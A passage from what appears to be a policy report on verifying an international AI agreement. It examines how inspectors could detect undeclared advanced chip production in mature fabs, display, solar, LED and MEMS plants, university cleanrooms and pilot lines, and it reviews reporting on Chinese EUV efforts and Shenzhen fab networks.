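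The public evidence has changed less than the rules, and still appears to consist of the layout of the buildings, who owns them, and the fact that SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips. An inspector who could spend a few days at one end of the bridge reading the codes on passing wafers would learn more than this evidence has revealed.

### Checking rooms and machines

Inspectors could begin by comparing the site with its declared plans, a process called design information verification. Baker writes that IAEA inspectors at nuclear plants take simple measurements during and after construction, and sometimes use equipment that can detect altered walls or nearby underground rooms. The same methods would work in a fab. Inspectors could also follow pipes and exhaust ducts, since a hidden bay of etching tools would need gas, vacuum pumps and a connection to the scrubbers.

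Inspectors of an existing fab could not have watched its construction, so they would have to survey the finished building thoroughly once, including the subfab. Later changes would be easier to spot, because cameras and door seals can show whether anyone has entered a closed area since the last visit.

Inspectors would also need an inventory of tools, with serial numbers to compare with the manufacturers' sales records. This should catch an undeclared scanner, which is about as big as a lorry trailer and comes from one of very few companies. It would be less reliable for smaller machines, because many etching and deposition tools consist of several chambers around a shared robot, and a fab can replace one chamber without changing the number on the frame. The same etcher can also run 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre recipes on the same day.

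An atomic layer deposition tool in a mature-node fab would raise some suspicion but wouldn't prove advanced production, because mature fabs also use these tools to make some image sensors and power chips. Many such tools, alongside new epitaxy machines and metrology far better than the declared products need, would be more suspicious. Even then, the operator could say it was developing a better mature process, so inspectors would have to examine the wafers.

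### Accounting for the wafers

A fab's wafers should balance in much the same way as a company's accounts:

wafers bought = product wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + test wafers used up + increase in stock

Suppose the fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month diverts 300 of them, or 0.75 percent. If breakage and processing errors normally ruin 2 percent of its product wafers, it scraps 800 a month. Fabs also run test wafers through their machines to measure films and count particles. If these amount to 20 percent of starts, the fab uses another 8,000 a month, though it can polish and reuse most of them. The operator could report the missing 300 as extra scrap or worn-out test wafers.

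A statistical check might catch this eventually. Suppose honest scrap varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 200 wafers. An extra 300 in one month is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance about once in 15 months. Over a year the diversion reaches 3,600 wafers. If the months are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 690, so the diversion is more than five standard deviations, far too many to be chance. But inspectors would need to know the honest scrap rate, and a state that inflated its scrap figures before the agreement began would make the diversion part of the baseline.

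Counting individual wafers would be much better. Nuclear inspectors can measure powders and liquids only approximately, but wafers are separate objects, and most 300-millimetre wafers already carry a laser-marked code. Inspectors could require the fab to keep every scrapped wafer until they had read its code. If the operator claimed that 300 wafers had shattered, it would have to produce 38 kilograms of fragments. It could make up that weight with broken test wafers, so inspectors would also need to check enough of the fragments for codes and circuit patterns.

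Numbering would not help inspectors find wafers that never entered the records. Wafers travel 25 to a box, so the fab could smuggle in 300 blank ones by hiding 12 boxes in a delivery of spare parts. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine wafers inside the fab and on their way out.

### Looking at the wafers themselves

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a sample of chips, possibly while the wafers are still in production, to check that they contain required security features. The same method would also expose advanced chips in a mature fab, because an electron microscope shows whether a transistor is flat or has fins. A wafer of H100-size dies would be obvious without a microscope, because it carries only about 63 large rectangles instead of hundreds or thousands of small ones. A state could design smaller dies and join them later, but a microscope would still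 distinguish a 7-nanometre wafer from a 28-nanometre one.

Baker gives a formula for the number of items inspectors need to examine. For a single round of random checks, it becomes:

number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one forbidden item, M is the number of forbidden items, and N is the total number of items. The table applies the formula to the example fab, which is assumed to have 1,000 declared tools, 50 undeclared tools, and 300 declared products with 45 masks each. Half-finished wafers move around the fab in sealed pods of 25. If a legal wafer takes two months to process and a 7-nanometre wafer takes three, about 900 hidden wafers would be in the fab at any time, filling 36 pods.

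| What inspectors check | Forbidden | Total | Checks for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 50 | 1,050 | 48 |
| Pods of half-finished wafers | 36 | 3,236 | 206 |
| Boxes of finished wafers leaving in one month | 12 | 1,612 | 309 |
| Masks | 80 | 13,580 | 390 |

Checking 309 boxes a month is manageable, at about 10 a day. If inspectors checked only 100 a month, they would have a 53 percent chance of finding a forbidden box in the first month and a 99 percent chance within six months, provided the diversion continued.

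The formula only works if forbidden items are mixed with the rest and inspectors recognise them. Sampling would miss anything in a hidden room, so inspectors would also need to survey the building. An operator with a day's notice could move suspicious pods elsewhere. But some wafers would be between steps that allow only a short wait, and their surfaces would degrade if the move took too long. Surprise visits would increase this risk, because the operator could not plan production around them.

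### Masks and scanner logs

A fab cannot print a chip without its masks, and they are hard to explain away, but pattern density could easily mislead inspectors. With multiple patterning, each mask may carry only every other line, so the pattern on a single 7-nanometre mask can be little denser than a 28-nanometre pattern. The number of masks for each layer and the size of the chip are better clues. A mask for an ordinary controller chip repeats the same small pattern many times, while a mask for an H100-size processor has one die that fills nearly the whole field.

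Scanners keep logs, including which mask they used, how many wafers they exposed and how well the layers lined up. In the example fab, the hidden wafers would account for 10,500 of around 400,000 exposures. The total alone would not reveal them, because fabs routinely strip the resist from badly exposed wafers and print them again, and a rework rate of 2 or 3 percent is not unusual. The pattern of use would be more revealing, since a batch that returned to the immersion scanners 35 times would stand out in a fab where the others return 10 times.

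The operator could edit the logs, so Baker proposes installing instruments on the machines or their power supplies. For example, a sealed sensor could count the scanner's laser pulses, and inspectors could compare its total with the log. To cheat undetected, the operator would have to spend years keeping false records that matched the sensor, the masks, the wafer codes and the deliveries.

Toolmakers could provide another check. Patel and colleagues say that all advanced chipmaking tools report some data to their makers and local service staff, although China's national security laws stop American companies from sharing it with foreign parties. A treaty could require the host country to allow that sharing. ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron, unlike American toolmakers, may still service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The MATCH Act would try to end that servicing.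 Ending it could weaken an advanced line, but would also remove some of the few outsiders who see inside it.

### Watching the gates

The United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to live beside the other's missile factories. Baker reports that teams of 30 watched the perimeter and examined outgoing objects at a few designated gates, using tape measures, scales and sometimes an X-ray scanner. They only had to check objects large enough to hold a forbidden missile. Baker proposes similar monitoring at fabs to catch undeclared chips going out and undeclared machines or parts coming in.

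Monitoring the gate would work better for machines than for chips, because dozens of large crates would be difficult to get past it. At the yield assumed earlier, a month's production of 300 wafers contains 8,400 working H100-size dies. Once cut apart, they would weigh about 12 kilograms and take up around five litres, which would fit in a backpack. To catch them, monitors would have to search staff and their bags every day, and a state could reasonably object to that.

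Inspectors could instead look for the saws that cut wafers into dies. Many fabs ship whole wafers to a packaging plant, so they have little need for a production saw, though their laboratories may own a small one. If dies could leave only on whole wafers, anyone smuggling them out would have to carry flat boxes about 30 centimetres across, which are much harder to get past a guard than loose dies.

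Cameras would be useful at the gates, the mask store and any area the operator says is closed. They would show little on the production floor, because every pod looks the same from outside and the machines process wafers behind panels.

The record of nuclear inspections at declared sites is encouraging. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but neither went through with it. Inspections may well have deterred others. But uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can detect, and the IAEA has had decades to refine its methods. A new fab inspectorate would have to learn what normal operation looks like while a state might already be cheating.

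### The trade-secret objection

Chipmakers would object that these inspections expose their most valuable information. Recipes, yields and maintenance records show how a company makes its chips, and masks show its customers' designs. Inspectors might come from countries with rival chip industries. Baker thinks examining chipmaking machines directly could be more difficult and disruptive than checking finished chips, and raise stronger security concerns.

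He also shows that states have accepted intrusive inspections of very sensitive places. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors in. The hosts escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and provided some of their equipment, which the inspectors could test for tampering. The comparison is limited because a fab inspector has to learn something about the product, whereas a missile inspector could measure the outside of a canister and leave the contents alone.

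To find out whether a fab makes advanced chips, inspectors need to know whether the transistors have fins, how far apart they are and how large the die is. They do not need the circuit design. An instrument approved by both sides could measure a sample and report only "permitted" or "not permitted". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the related point that giving inspectors more access to data centres reduces the need for new technology. A fab that refused to show its wafers would have to wait for someone to build and test such an instrument.

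Another approach is to change who sees the data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. It mainly addresses tampering with chips during design or manufacture, and concludes that no single technique offers enough protection. The same is probably true of diversion, since an operator could defeat any one of the checks described here by falsifying one set of records.

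A more practical complaint is that inspections would disrupt production. Baker notes that the IAEA's yearly inventories tend to require a shutdown, and that one at a large plant can occupy up to 10 inspectors for 7 to 14 days. If wafers from the example fab sold for $3,000 each, every lost day would cost about $4 million in sales. Inspectors could avoid most of this disruption by checking pods in storage and reading wafer codes as the fab moves the wafers.

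A 28-nanometre fab also has fewer secrets to protect than an advanced one, because its process has been in production for more than a decade and several companies have comparable versions. A fab that makes chips for weapons is a harder case, and many of those chips use mature nodes. The host could close a bay to inspectors on grounds of national security, and a bay of 1,500 square metres would be large enough for the additional tools. Inspectors could still count the pods going in and out, measure the bay's electricity and gas use, and ask to examine a few of its wafers with the permitted-or-not instrument. An agreement would need to settle those rights before any bay was closed.

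## Could a display, LED, solar or MEMS plant hide chip production?

A mature-node fab has many of the machines a hidden chip line needs, but inspectors would know to look there. A state might not have to declare a factory that makes television screens or solar cells, and the factory would still give it a reason to own and staff a cleanroom and to buy silane. But few display, LED, solar or MEMS plants are both large enough to conceal a chip line and equipped with suitable machines.

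The table compares typical commercial plants with the earlier example line, which starts 3,000 wafers a month. The values are rough, and individual plants vary a lot. MEMS (microelectromechanical systems) are tiny mechanical devices made on silicon, such as the sensors that detect which way up a phone is. Class 100 air is allowed to hold 100 times as many particles as class 1 air.

| | Display | LED or gallium nitride | Solar cell | MEMS | Advanced line |
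|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Glass sheets, up to 2.9 × 3.4 m | Sapphire or silicon discs, 100–200 mm | Silicon squares, 182–210 mm | Silicon wafers, 150–200 mm | Silicon wafers, 300 mm |
| Finest printed feature | 1.5–3 µm | 2 µm for LEDs, 0.1 µm for some radio chips | 20–30 µm | 0.5–2 µm | About 0.02 µm |
| Cleanroom class | 100–1,000 | 100–10,000 | 10,000 or none | 10–1,000 | 1–100 |
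| Floor vibration | VC-B to VC-C | VC-A to VC-C | Ordinary factory floor | VC-B to VC-C | VC-D to VC-E |
| Main gases and chemicals | Silane, ammonia, nitrogen trifluoride, metal etchants | Ammonia, hydrogen, trimethylgallium, chlorine | Silane, ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, potassium hydroxide | Sulphur hexafluoride, hydrofluoric acid, potassium hydroxide | Silane, nitrogen trifluoride, arsine, phosphine, very pure acids |
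| Power, MW | 50–150 | 5–30 | 20–70 | 3–20 | 16–24 |
| Production floor, m² | 50,000–200,000 | 3,000–30,000 | 20,000–100,000 | 2,000–15,000 | 8,000 |

### Display plants

A display factory builds millions of transistors on each sheet of glass, using the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching as a chip fab. Its features are about 100 times larger, but the two plants look much alike from outside.

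A large display plant is the best cover for a chip line's size and power use. The example line would take up 8 percent of a 100,000-square-metre cleanroom and add about a fifth to the load of a plant that draws 100 megawatts.

The hidden chip line's gas purchases would be even easier to conceal. Display makers and chipmakers both clean their deposition chambers with nitrogen trifluoride. A display plant that processes 90,000 sheets a month, each 2.2 by 2.5 metres, handles about 495,000 square metres of glass, while 3,000 wafers cover 212 square metres. Even if a square metre of wafer took 50 times as much gas as a square metre of glass, the hidden line would increase the plant's purchases by only about 2 percent. Makers of phone screens also use ultraviolet lasers and implant boron into silicon films, so they have a reason to buy some of the same laser gases and dopants as a chip fab.

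An inspector inside the building would see the difference between a display plant and a chip fab within minutes. Display robots carry sheets of glass the size of a garage door, not 300-millimetre wafers. Display exposure machines mostly use light of 365 to 436 nanometres, so a 193-nanometre immersion scanner would have no role in making displays. Neither would a microscope that measures lines to a fraction of a nanometre.

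Purchase records could also expose the chip line, because a display company would have no use for acids as pure as those an advanced fab needs. Display makers can tolerate several parts per billion of metal in their acids, but advanced fabs need it kept to around ten parts per trillion.

Microdisplays, the tiny screens in headsets, are an exception because some companies build them on 300-millimetre silicon wafers. A plant that makes them has a good reason to own wafer robots and sealed pods. However, it usually buys wafers on which a chip foundry has already made the transistors, so its operators would still struggle to explain an immersion scanner.

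### LED and gallium nitride plants

An LED plant is poor cover for a chip fab. It grows thin crystal layers of gallium nitride on small sapphire discs, using ammonia and trimethylgallium in reactors at about 1,000°C. It then needs only a few lithography steps, with features no finer than about 2 micrometres.

Gallium nitride chips for chargers and radio equipment are a better cover, because manufacturers often grow them on silicon. Display Daily's *Jiufeng Mountain Laboratory Announces Breakthrough in 100nm GaN Wafer Technology* describes a Chinese laboratory's process for making transistors with gates 100 nanometres long, and mentions its work on 8-inch (200-millimetre) silicon-based wafers. The German company Infineon announced gallium nitride on 300-millimetre wafers in September 2024, so even tools for wafers of that size no longer rule out a gallium nitride plant.

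A 100-nanometre gate would still not justify immersion lithography. The gates are lines spaced far apart, and an electron beam or an older DUV scanner can print them. The plant would also have few reasons to own the dozens of deposition and etching tools that multiple patterning requires.

### Solar plants

Solar cells need no lithography. The factory roughens squares of silicon in potassium hydroxide, adds boron or phosphorus, deposits a few thin films and prints silver lines through a screen.

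A solar plant would account for large deliveries of silicon and silane, and sometimes for atomic-layer deposition, which many solar manufacturers use to make a film of aluminium oxide. A plant that makes 10 gigawatts of cells a year uses more than 3 million square silicon wafers a day and draws roughly 65 megawatts. The baseline of 300 round wafers a month would fill twelve boxes, which would be hard to notice in the plant's freight records.

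A chip line hidden in a solar factory would need its own cleanroom, with cleaner air and a much steadier floor than any step in solar production requires. An inspector who found a class 100 room there could question its purpose without understanding the machines in it.

### MEMS plants

MEMS factories have the most useful tools. They etch, implant and heat silicon wafers, and they have electron microscopes. But most use 150 or 200 millimetre wafers, and their machines usually cannot take larger ones. MEMS plants are also small, so adding the example line would nearly double the power use of even a large one, and the hidden cleanroom would often be bigger than the declared one.

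A state could more easily use a MEMS plant to hide part of the packaging. The interposer, the silicon sheet that connects a processor to its memory, needs both deep metal-filled holes and wiring about 0.4 micrometres wide. The better MEMS plants can make both. By the formula used earlier, a 200-millimetre wafer holds about nine interposers of 1,500 square millimetres, so 100,000 packages a year would take around 930 wafers a month. Many commercial MEMS plants process more than that.

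Running one of these plants would not justify having an immersion scanner, but a state that already owns scanners might not have to explain a purchase. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. Inspectors would need to locate all of those machines, including any said to be in warehouses.

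### Why the two lines would have to stay apart

Materials that are harmless or necessary in the declared product can ruin an advanced chip. A common limit for metals on a wafer is about 10¹⁰ atoms per square centimetre, or one metal atom for every 70,000 silicon atoms on the surface.

Gold, which LED and MEMS makers use for electrical contacts and bonding, is among the worst contaminants. In hot silicon it spreads quickly and creates sites where electrons and holes (the gaps that electrons leave behind) recombine, which makes transistors leak current. Copper spreads even faster. At 900°C it can cross the thickness of a wafer in a couple of minutes, so a smear on the back can damage transistors on the front. Chipmakers use copper for wiring, but they seal it behind barrier layers.

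Gallium does damage differently, by replacing silicon atoms in the crystal and acting as a dopant, much as boron does. This changes how parts of the transistor conduct. Gallium also passes easily through silicon dioxide, which blocks many other dopants.

Alkali metals such as sodium and potassium form charged atoms that drift through the insulating layer under a transistor's gate. They change the voltage at which the transistor switches on, by up to:

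voltage shift = q × N × t ÷ ε

Here q is the charge on one ion, N is the number of ions per unit area, t is the thickness of the insulator and ε is its permittivity, a measure of how it responds to an electric field. With 10¹⁰ ions per square centimetre, a silicon dioxide layer 100 nanometres thick gives a shift of 46 millivolts. At 1 nanometre, closer to the electrical thickness in a modern transistor, it is only 0.5 millivolts. Sodium therefore affects the switching voltage much less than it did in the 1960s, but it can still weaken a thin insulator until it leaks or breaks down. People carry sodium on their skin, and the etching baths in solar and MEMS plants add potassium.

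Metals spread mainly by contact, on robot arms, wafer holders, boxes, gloves and the walls of shared baths. The hidden line would therefore need its own tools and containers, and staff who changed clothes before moving between the two areas. It would also need separate air, mostly because of vapours. A gallium nitride reactor can use tens of litres of ammonia a minute, most of which passes through unreacted, and even traces would spoil the DUV resist. Scrubbers catch most of it, but the chip line would still need chemical filters and an air intake well away from the reactors' exhaust.

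One company can make chips from both silicon and gallium nitride. TSMC, a silicon foundry, has made gallium nitride chips for years but plans to leave that business within two years, China Electronics News (2025) reports. Its customer Navitas is moving production to Powerchip, another silicon foundry, according to the same report. TSMC attributed its exit to the market and its long-term strategy. Contamination would therefore make a shared site more expensive but would not rule it out.

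The separation could itself be a clue for inspectors. A solar plant has no obvious reason to keep people who handle silver paste out of one wing, or to give that wing its own air supply. Inspectors could also wipe surfaces and exhaust ducts and test for hafnium, which is in the gate insulators of advanced chips but is used in few solar, LED or display processes. A trace would not prove that the plant made AI chips, since some 28-nanometre processes also use hafnium, but the operator would have to explain it.

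### Pengjin and PXW

Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up across the street from PXW in Shenzhen, in southern China, is the closest real example of a gallium nitride plant as possible cover. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues published a satellite image of its unfinished cleanroom. Because Pengjin was not on the US Entity List, it could import nearly all advanced Western chipmaking tools, except a few controlled types such as EUV scanners.

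The image shows where the buildings stand. The claim that PXW would use Pengjin's tools is an inference from the buildings' locations, the companies' different legal status and their reported links to Huawei. The article does not document any tool or wafer crossing the street. If the companies did cooperate, moving the tools would be simpler than sharing them, because each tool would cross only once, while wafers might have to cross many times.

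Reports also differ on what PXW makes. Patel and colleagues call it a producer of advanced logic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, which draws on an industry association's presentation, describes PXW's fab as specialising in image sensors and radio chips. Both descriptions could be true at different times. If only the second is true, PXW may have had no advanced line for Pengjin to help.

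Ownership is stronger evidence of a connection than the image. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a state investor, wholly owns both Pengjin and PXW. The article cites Korean press reports in which unnamed industry insiders say that Huawei runs these and other companies behind the scenes, with at least 11 fabs among them. Its breakdown of production fabs lists two for PXW and none for Pengjin. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) notes that Huawei denies the network exists.

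In December 2024, the US government tightened its controls on PXW and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) includes Shenzhen Pengxinxu but not Pengjin. Pengxinxu appears to be the company that Patel and colleagues call Pensun, whose new fab they had pictured next to an SMIC site. If so, the agency restricted only one of the two neighbours in the article. It gave no reason for omitting Pengjin, and may have had less evidence that the company could contribute to advanced chips.

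The later congressional report again concentrated on other companies, singling out SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, according to PYMNTS. There is still no public evidence that Pengjin's cleanroom has supplied PXW with tools, and no clear evidence that the cleanroom makes gallium nitride chips in volume.

Another Shenzhen site shows how hard it is to identify a plant's operator from satellite images. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes a Financial Times investigation of three plants in Guanlan. The newspaper had satellite images but relied on human sources and site visits to work out who ran the plants. Tsai and Li nevertheless cite sources who think the plant it attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SwaySure.

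The MATCH Act, the US bill described earlier, would address part of this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version of the bill, would have agencies identify the facilities involved in producing China's advanced chips every year, taking subsidiaries and affiliates into account. Patel and colleagues wanted monthly updates and checks on neighboring sites, because a state can set up a new company faster than regulators can list it. A treaty could avoid this delay by giving inspectors access to any large cleanroom, whatever its owner says it makes.

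### Converting an idle plant

A disused display or solar factory would spare the state the most visible part of the work, because the building, road and substation would already be there, and years of satellite images would show nothing unusual about them. By McGuire's estimate of equipment costs, even a free building would save at most 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and the cost of adapting it would reduce that saving.

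Companies have converted such plants, though for less demanding work. The Japanese chipmaker Rohm bought a former solar factory in Kunitomi in November 2023 and planned to start making silicon carbide power chips there about a year later. Power chips have far coarser features than AI processors. Rohm budgeted about 289 billion yen ($2 billion) for its wider silicon carbide expansion, which included the plant.

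TSMC agreed in August 2024 to pay about $530 million for a display factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and began installing packaging equipment there in 2025. This conversion is a closer precedent for a state that wants AI chips, because packaging needs a lot of clean floor space and can tolerate more vibration than advanced lithography can.

Even a change from one kind of chip to another takes time. Texas Instruments bought a 300-millimetre memory fab in Lehi, Utah, for $900 million in October 2021 and began making its own chips there in December 2022. That took 14 months in a building designed for chipmaking, with a mature process the company already knew.

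Secretly converting a plant to an advanced node would probably take at least two years to produce the first complete wafer, and longer to reach useful yields, though no public case provides a direct test. The builders would have to install systems for purer water and gas, replace air filters and strengthen the floor under the scanners. Many display factories have production areas on several storeys, so only the lowest would be suitable for scanners on piers that rise from the ground.

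The state would also have to decide whether to continue the plant's old business. Real production would explain the power use and deliveries, but it would bring ordinary workers and customers close to the hidden line. If production stopped, observers could ask why a closed factory still used 20 megawatts and ran its cooling towers in winter.

A large display plant might be more useful for hiding AI chips in operation than for hiding their production. After Sharp stopped making television panels in Sakai, Japan, in 2024, SoftBank agreed to buy part of the site for about 100 billion yen and planned a 150-megawatt data centre there. That is 50% more power than the baseline of 100,000 H100s needs. A data centre also needs no scanners or class 1 air, so inspectors who find a supposedly idle display plant drawing that much power should probably look for racks of computers first.

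## Could university cleanrooms and research pilot lines hide chip production?

Equipment that would look out of place in a display or solar plant can look normal at a research site. Research sites have good reasons to own electron microscopes and atomic-layer deposition tools, and a few own an EUV scanner. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph of a partly assembled scanner at imec in Belgium. But most research sites could not make AI chips in useful numbers, and those that could are as large as a small fab.

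University cleanrooms are the most common kind of research site. Dozens or hundreds of students and staff share the machines and book them by the hour, mostly to process wafers of 100 to 200 millimetres or pieces of wafers. A national institute has permanent staff, steadier funding and often a guarded gate, and it may build machines as well as use them. A 300-millimetre pilot line, like the one in Albany, has the tools to take full-size wafers through a complete advanced process.

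### What an electron beam can write in a year

Few universities have an advanced scanner. For their finest patterns they use an electron-beam writer, which steers a focused beam across the resist and needs no mask. It can draw lines as fine as those on an AI chip, but it draws them one spot at a time:

writing time = dose × area ÷ beam current

The dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) reports one job that used a beam of about 1 nanoampere and a dose of about 230 microcoulombs per square centimetre. At those settings, a test patch a tenth of a millimetre wide takes 23 seconds and a full square centimetre takes 64 hours.

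An H100-size die covers 8.14 square centimetres. If the pattern fills 30 percent of that area, the beam takes 6.5 days to write each layer. If the beam writes only the 20 finest layers and ordinary machines print the rest, one die takes 130 days. The machine can therefore write about three dies a year, of which roughly one works at the 44 percent yield assumed earlier.

Many writers can run at 100 times that current, but the beam becomes wider and the lines less sharp. Even if the lines stayed sharp, one machine would produce about 125 working dies a year, so the baseline of 100,000 would take around 800 machines running continuously.

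*Improving the Resolution and Throughput of Achromatic Talbot Lithography* (2018) cites Tennant's law, under which halving the size of the features cuts the area written per hour by a factor of 32. The paper mentions nanoimprint lithography, which copies a pattern from a stamp, as a much faster alternative. A university could write a stamp slowly and use it many times, but any defect in the stamp would appear on every copy.

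Adding more beams helps, but the machine must then handle an enormous flow of data. *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) cites an estimate that writing one wafer a minute at 22 nanometres would take about 48.7 terabits a second. The baseline of 300 wafers a month, with 20 written layers each, means writing one layer every seven minutes, which would still take about 7 terabits a second, and more for finer chips.

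The best-known multibeam machines write masks. Platzgummer's *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* describes one designed to finish a mask in under 10 hours. A 300-millimetre wafer has about five times the area of a mask's pattern. At the same speed, writing 20 layers on a wafer would take about 43 days, so the machine could write eight or nine wafers a year, with about 240 good dies. That estimate is optimistic, because a mask carries the pattern at four times the size it has on the wafer. The machine would be more valuable to a secret fab for making masks, since it could write the 80 or so needed for a 7-nanometre chip in about a month. Inspectors should therefore ask research centres for a record of every mask they write.

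de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, considers whether multibeam writing could serve low-volume chipmakers, for whom EUV is not commercially viable. A secret fab would be just such a chipmaker. Designers have proposed an array of 88 small electron columns that would make the cuts in ready-printed lines at about five wafers an hour. If each wafer needed ten rounds of cuts, 300 wafers would take 600 hours, which just fits into a month. Such a machine would still need a scanner to print the lines, and it would belong in a production line rather than a shared university cleanroom.

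### Process steps, but not chips

The same figures show why a university can be useful to a secret programme without supplying it with chips. A researcher can write a few hundred test transistors in a morning, try a new etch on them, and measure the result the same day. That is enough to compare resists or study how a film grows on a fin, and doing this research trains people who could later work in a fab.

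Making a whole processor in a university cleanroom is harder. A university usually has at most one machine of each type, and its many users bring in contaminating metals. An etch recipe that works on a 100-millimetre wafer also needs a lot of adjustment on a 300-millimetre machine, where the gas and heat spread differently.

National institutes have better equipment and more discipline, but without a full set of 300-millimetre tools they cannot finish an advanced processor either. Their most useful products would be machines, parts and trained specialists.

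A pilot line can produce chips, but how many depends mostly on yield, which is often poor where engineers keep changing the process. The table uses the earlier formulas. For the pilot lines, the high figure assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre and the low figure assumes 0.5, which leaves only about one working H100-size die per wafer.

| Site | Working H100-size dies a year |
|---|---|
| University with one electron-beam writer | 1 to 125, if it could do every other step |
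| National institute without a full 300 mm line | None |
| Pilot line running 1,000 wafers a year | 1,100 to 28,000 |
| Pilot line running 10,000 wafers a year | 11,000 to 280,000 |

The 10,000 wafers are roughly Albany's full capacity. A line of that size would have to give up more than a third of its capacity to make the baseline of 3,600 wafers, even at the better yield. Its researchers would notice, since those wafers would displace around 14,000 of the shorter experimental runs they depend on. A state could tell them that a military customer had taken the capacity, but hundreds of people would then know part of the secret.

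### The laboratory in Shenzhen

The best-documented secret chip project of recent years was in a research laboratory. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former employees of the Dutch company ASML built it by reverse-engineering the company's scanners. The account relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government did not respond to questions.

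The Shenzhen team's EUV machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced models are about as big as a school bus. The team failed to match that size, then made its version many times larger to get more power. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

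One recruit, a veteran Chinese engineer from ASML, received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to use those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Many recruits had recently retired from ASML, so they had the knowledge but fewer professional ties.

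About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a part successfully earn a bonus. Huawei coordinates a wider network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, and it keeps its chip teams separate from one another. Team members often sleep on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to phones.

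Many of the parts came from older ASML machines or from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, with intermediary companies sometimes hiding the final buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

### How the project came out

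Nobody has published the Shenzhen laboratory's opening date. China began its drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019, so preparations could have stayed hidden for up to six years. The finished prototype stayed hidden for much less time. Xataka's *ASML advierte* notes that word of Huawei testing a Chinese EUV machine leaked in March 2025, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) covered the Reuters investigation on 17 December.

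The early leak got the schedule wrong. *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* (AleksandarK) placed a machine at Huawei's site in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found that China's EUV prototype had still produced no chips as of August 2026. The leak may have described a different machine or given a garbled account of this prototype.

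Reuters learned of the laboratory from people, not satellite images, although public documents provided context. A former head of light-source technology at ASML had joined a Shanghai institute, and his team there filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun, which helped get the prototype working, offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries in online advertisements. Asia Times (2025) adds that Chinese media had described two teams working in parallel on EUV light sources. The state could hide the building and the names of the staff more easily than their research field.

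Governments may have known more than the press, so the case is weak evidence of how long a treaty inspectorate would have taken to find the machine. A machine under development is also easier to hide than a fab. A tool laboratory needs no steady supply of wafers, ships nothing, and can stop for a month without wasting a batch. A scanner is only one of the 150 to 300 tools in a minimum line.

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to set the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV. They argue that a machine that makes light, or a few chips under controlled conditions, is not the milestone that matters.

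That is right for competition between chip industries, but a secret line could threaten a treaty sooner, because it would not have to be profitable or run at commercial scale. If each of the baseline's 300 wafers a month needed 15 EUV exposures, the line would make 4,500 exposures a month. ASML scanners with light sources of about 250 watts expose roughly 160 wafers an hour. A scanner with a 15-watt source might expose 10 an hour, enough to complete a month's exposures in 450 hours. The optics and wafer stages would still have to be good enough, and the Shenzhen prototype falls short in those areas.

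### News since the Reuters report

China has become more open about parts of this work. In October 2026, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

Around the same time, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, displayed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company did not switch it on, and probably measures power at the plasma rather than after the mirror that collects the light. If a third of the light got through, the secret line imagined above would need at least two of these light sources. Experts quoted by Jo (2026),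 in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years, and suspect that the announcements are partly meant to attract money and weaken support for export controls.

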